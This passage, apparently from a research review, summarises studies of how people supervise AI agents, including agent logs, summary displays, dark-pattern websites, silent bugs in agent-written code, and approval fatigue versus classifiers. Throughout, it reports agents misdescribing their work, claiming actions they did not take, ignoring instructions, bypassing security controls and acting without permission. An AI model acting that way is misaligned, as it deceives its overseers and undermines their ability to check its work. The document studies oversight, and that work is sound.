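The final answer is the agent's output, and the other parts make up a secondary display. The live view continuously shows the agent's state, while an approval request works more like an alarm. Users can also run several tasks at once and switch between them, but they see only one live view at a time.

The last column of the table is relevant to validity. The agent's text, unlike the live view, can misreport what happened in the browser. But the live view shows only the open page, and people miss whatever happens while they aren't watching.

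### The log and the cart

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI's display, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were:

| Task | Attempts | Ended wrong |
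|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, because it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Unlike the operators there, this participant could see the cart directly, in the other half of the screen.

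In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

In most of the recipe errors, by contrast, the agent had not scrolled down to a list of appetisers whose heading was already visible. An action list shows only what the agent did, so a user could read every line and find nothing wrong.

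These counts are for the person and the agent together. The study did not measure how often the agent would have failed alone, so it does not show how much the display helped. The agent was slow, and most participants wanted to leave it running and come back later, when they would face a long, repetitive log. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if the answer seemed odd. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which defeated the purpose of the search.

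### Shorter summaries and a checklist

If the log is too long, a designer can summarise it. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made.

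Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. With each summary, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Correct on wrong answers | Correct on right answers | Correct overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 390 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% | 525 s |

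Someone who rejected every answer without reading it would have been correct about 66% of the time, more often than participants were when using the flowchart or the citations. Each summary was used with different tasks, though, so some of the difference in accuracy between summaries may reflect how hard the tasks were.

Participants' written explanations are more informative than the scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still include one badly executed step, and a flowchart leaves out the detail that would reveal the mistake. But participants also felt lost when a summary differed too much from the agent's process, and they went back to the original log most often when using the specification.

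The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full log. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with one close to the original. Half the answers were wrong. The first two rows below are counts calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
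|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers found (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when finding an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence on accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence on accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with the redesigned display (Hedges' g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). The redesign did not help participants find more errors, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the original display.

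The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful signal. With the redesigned display, they were equally sure whether the answer was right or wrong, a loss of what Lee and See call resolution. The rise in confidence when people missed an error was large (g = 0.85), but the interval only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), and the estimate is based on 11 judgements with each display.

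The ticks may explain this, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick, so users who relied on the ticks had no independent check on its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks raised confidence. They also point out that participants had a browser and that many redid the task, which may have evened out accuracy between the displays. People who delegate a task to save time will seldom redo it.

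### Supervising through a split screen

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people watching an agent at work, whereas participants in the last two studies reviewed finished work. The researchers built websites with 16 "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users, such as a consent box ticked in advance or an extra item slipped into a shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. One panel showed the agent's plan in text, and the other showed its actions. Participants watched recordings rather than live activity, and could pause them, or skip them if they disagreed with the agent.

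Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance rose in only ten. It stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. The largest gain was for preselected options, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. When a website made people register unnecessarily, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

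It is also unclear how much of the gain came from supervision. The experiment compared people working alone with people watching Operator, which had avoided more of the traps than any other agent when the researchers tested six agents without supervisors. Operator itself may therefore account for some of the improvement. Supervisors also often avoided a trap without identifying it, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping a recording had no consequences for them in the experiment, but a user who wanted the shopping done would have to start again.

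Participants noticed less when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on revisiting the website that the bags might be too small. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

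The split screen added work as well. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. This took attention away from the web page, where the manipulation was. But when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, participants almost always examined what it was about to do.

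Displaying more of the agent's written reasoning could reduce supervisors' guesswork. In the tests without supervisors, some agents mentioned a manipulation in their reasoning but went along with it because avoiding it would have taken extra steps. A supervisor who read that text in time could have intervened. But the text often moves too fast to read. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how advanced AI systems reach their results.

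### Code that passes its checks

Programmers who supervise coding agents can test the result, which should make errors easier to find than on a web page. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how people use this advantage by asking 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

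Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a result, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks, but participants' average confidence that their code met the requirements did not.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
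| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Few of the failures came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the rest of the process broke down:

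- In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In five of those 35 cases they did not realise what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26.
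- They fixed two more defects by other routes.

A screen can show a test's result only after someone has thought of the test. In the billing task, neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a seemingly relevant test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal that the code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The step that failed most often was choosing what to check. Only 56% of cases included a check aimed at the task's own risks, whereas each later step succeeded 86% to 88% of the time. A more prominent display of the agent's actions or test results would not have helped in most of the failed cases, because nothing on the screen yet showed the defect. The check that passed was valid, but it covered less than participants thought.

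Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed or failed to fix the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, because people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other usually rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed. They also spent longer on defects they fixed (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time presumably went on the repair. Eye tracking did not reliably predict who would succeed.

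Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their confidence hardly changed. They targeted their checks better in the second half but did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between (p = 0.046). Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence that a single success can make people less careful again.

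Python skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

### Which failures people notice

These experiments planted errors or chose tasks likely to produce them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at the failures users run into in ordinary use. In 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, they identified 23 kinds of failure and 6,623 instances of them. In the most common kind (15% of instances), the agent kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13% of instances and departed from the expected course or an agreed plan in almost 12%. In another 10%, the agent reported actions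 it had not taken or otherwise misdescribed its work, as in the pizza order.

People can report only the failures they notice, so the share of reports describing each kind of failure is weak evidence of how often it occurs. Mittal and colleagues therefore showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, and 14 to 17 of them rated each kind of failure. Fifteen of 17 had encountered an agent that deferred to them against the evidence. Five of 17 had encountered one that bypassed a security control, and only one of 14 had encountered one that exposed private information.

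Users thought the kinds of failure they rated as more severe, including bypassing security controls and acting without permission, were harder to notice (Spearman's ρ = −0.61, p = 0.002). Flattery is visible on the screen, while a disabled safeguard may be one line among hundreds. However, these ratings don't measure whether people actually noticed failures, and users may assume that serious failures must be well hidden. People who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable and less severe than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. If the worst failures are the least visible, a user's record of trouble-free sessions is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

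### How often users approve and interrupt

When an agent requests approval, it stops and waits, so the request does not depend on the user noticing anything. The supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study examined such requests carefully, but each saw only a few, whereas users of a coding agent may see hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. At the time, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its requests.

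By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. To test more directly whether people catch commands they should refuse, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

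An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People caught only six of the 116 it let through, so having both review every command would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support a product change that makes the classifier replace most approval requests by default. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but none of their own code was at risk. Part of the decline over a session may also be a selection effect, if testers who approved quickly saw more requests. Neither point comes close to explaining a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and the classifier, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the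 user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share had passed 40% by about 750 sessions, and that interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

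This could be a sensible change from approving everything to watching for problems. But once users turn off approval requests, interrupting is their main way to object. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many of the agent's errors users missed.

### Fewer interruptions or more thought

Anthropic tries to reduce approval fatigue by interrupting people less. The classifier handles routine commands, and the user is told about a problem only when the agent cannot find a safer way to proceed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Mittal and colleagues also want users to stop approving single actions, and suggest displays that group an agent's actions by goal and prompt the user when the agent is about to change the terms of the task. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study similarly asked for the agent's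 questions to be gathered into a single interruption.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the number of requests is only part of the problem. They apply Bainbridge's point about unused skills to the judgement of people who supervise agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The agents may then get worse too. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries instead of doing work that survives scrutiny.

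Mitchell and colleagues therefore want interfaces that make people think. A user might have to record a view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important. They also want employers to add breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. In their view, the person who approves an agent's output should not gain from its approval. They argue that better explanations and logs would not be enough, because users have to read these with the same judgement that is wearing away, and because no interface can fix a working day with too many approvals.

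Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks, reviewing actions in batches and limiting what needs approval, so neither side defends a constant stream of requests. They disagree about whether people who are interrupted less will oversee the agent well when oversight is most needed.

Anthropic's data support interrupting users less often, at least for single commands. The data also suggest that people engage more with plans, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed and 3% of its requests to run a command. In some of those cases, users had probably changed their minds rather than caught an error. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, and departures from the expected course were among the most common complaints on Reddit. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate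 trust.

There is less evidence for adding friction. Mitchell and colleagues argue for it and list remedies, but they have not tested these on people supervising agents, and they concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. In Srivastava and colleagues' Mars-landing experiment, making people mark every chart did not measurably improve their decisions, so friction probably has to direct people to the right question. Prompting programmers to identify which requirement the passing check had not covered would address the point where most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants went wrong, but that study did not test such a prompt.

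The concern about skill is harder to dismiss. Better programmers found more silent defects, so if delegating work erodes skill, it will erode oversight too. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did only six short tasks, and Anthropic's testers were measured within a single session, so neither study can show what happens over months. To find out, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind. Repeating it over a year could show whether people who see fewer requests read them more carefully or lose the habit of reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of giving them a break.
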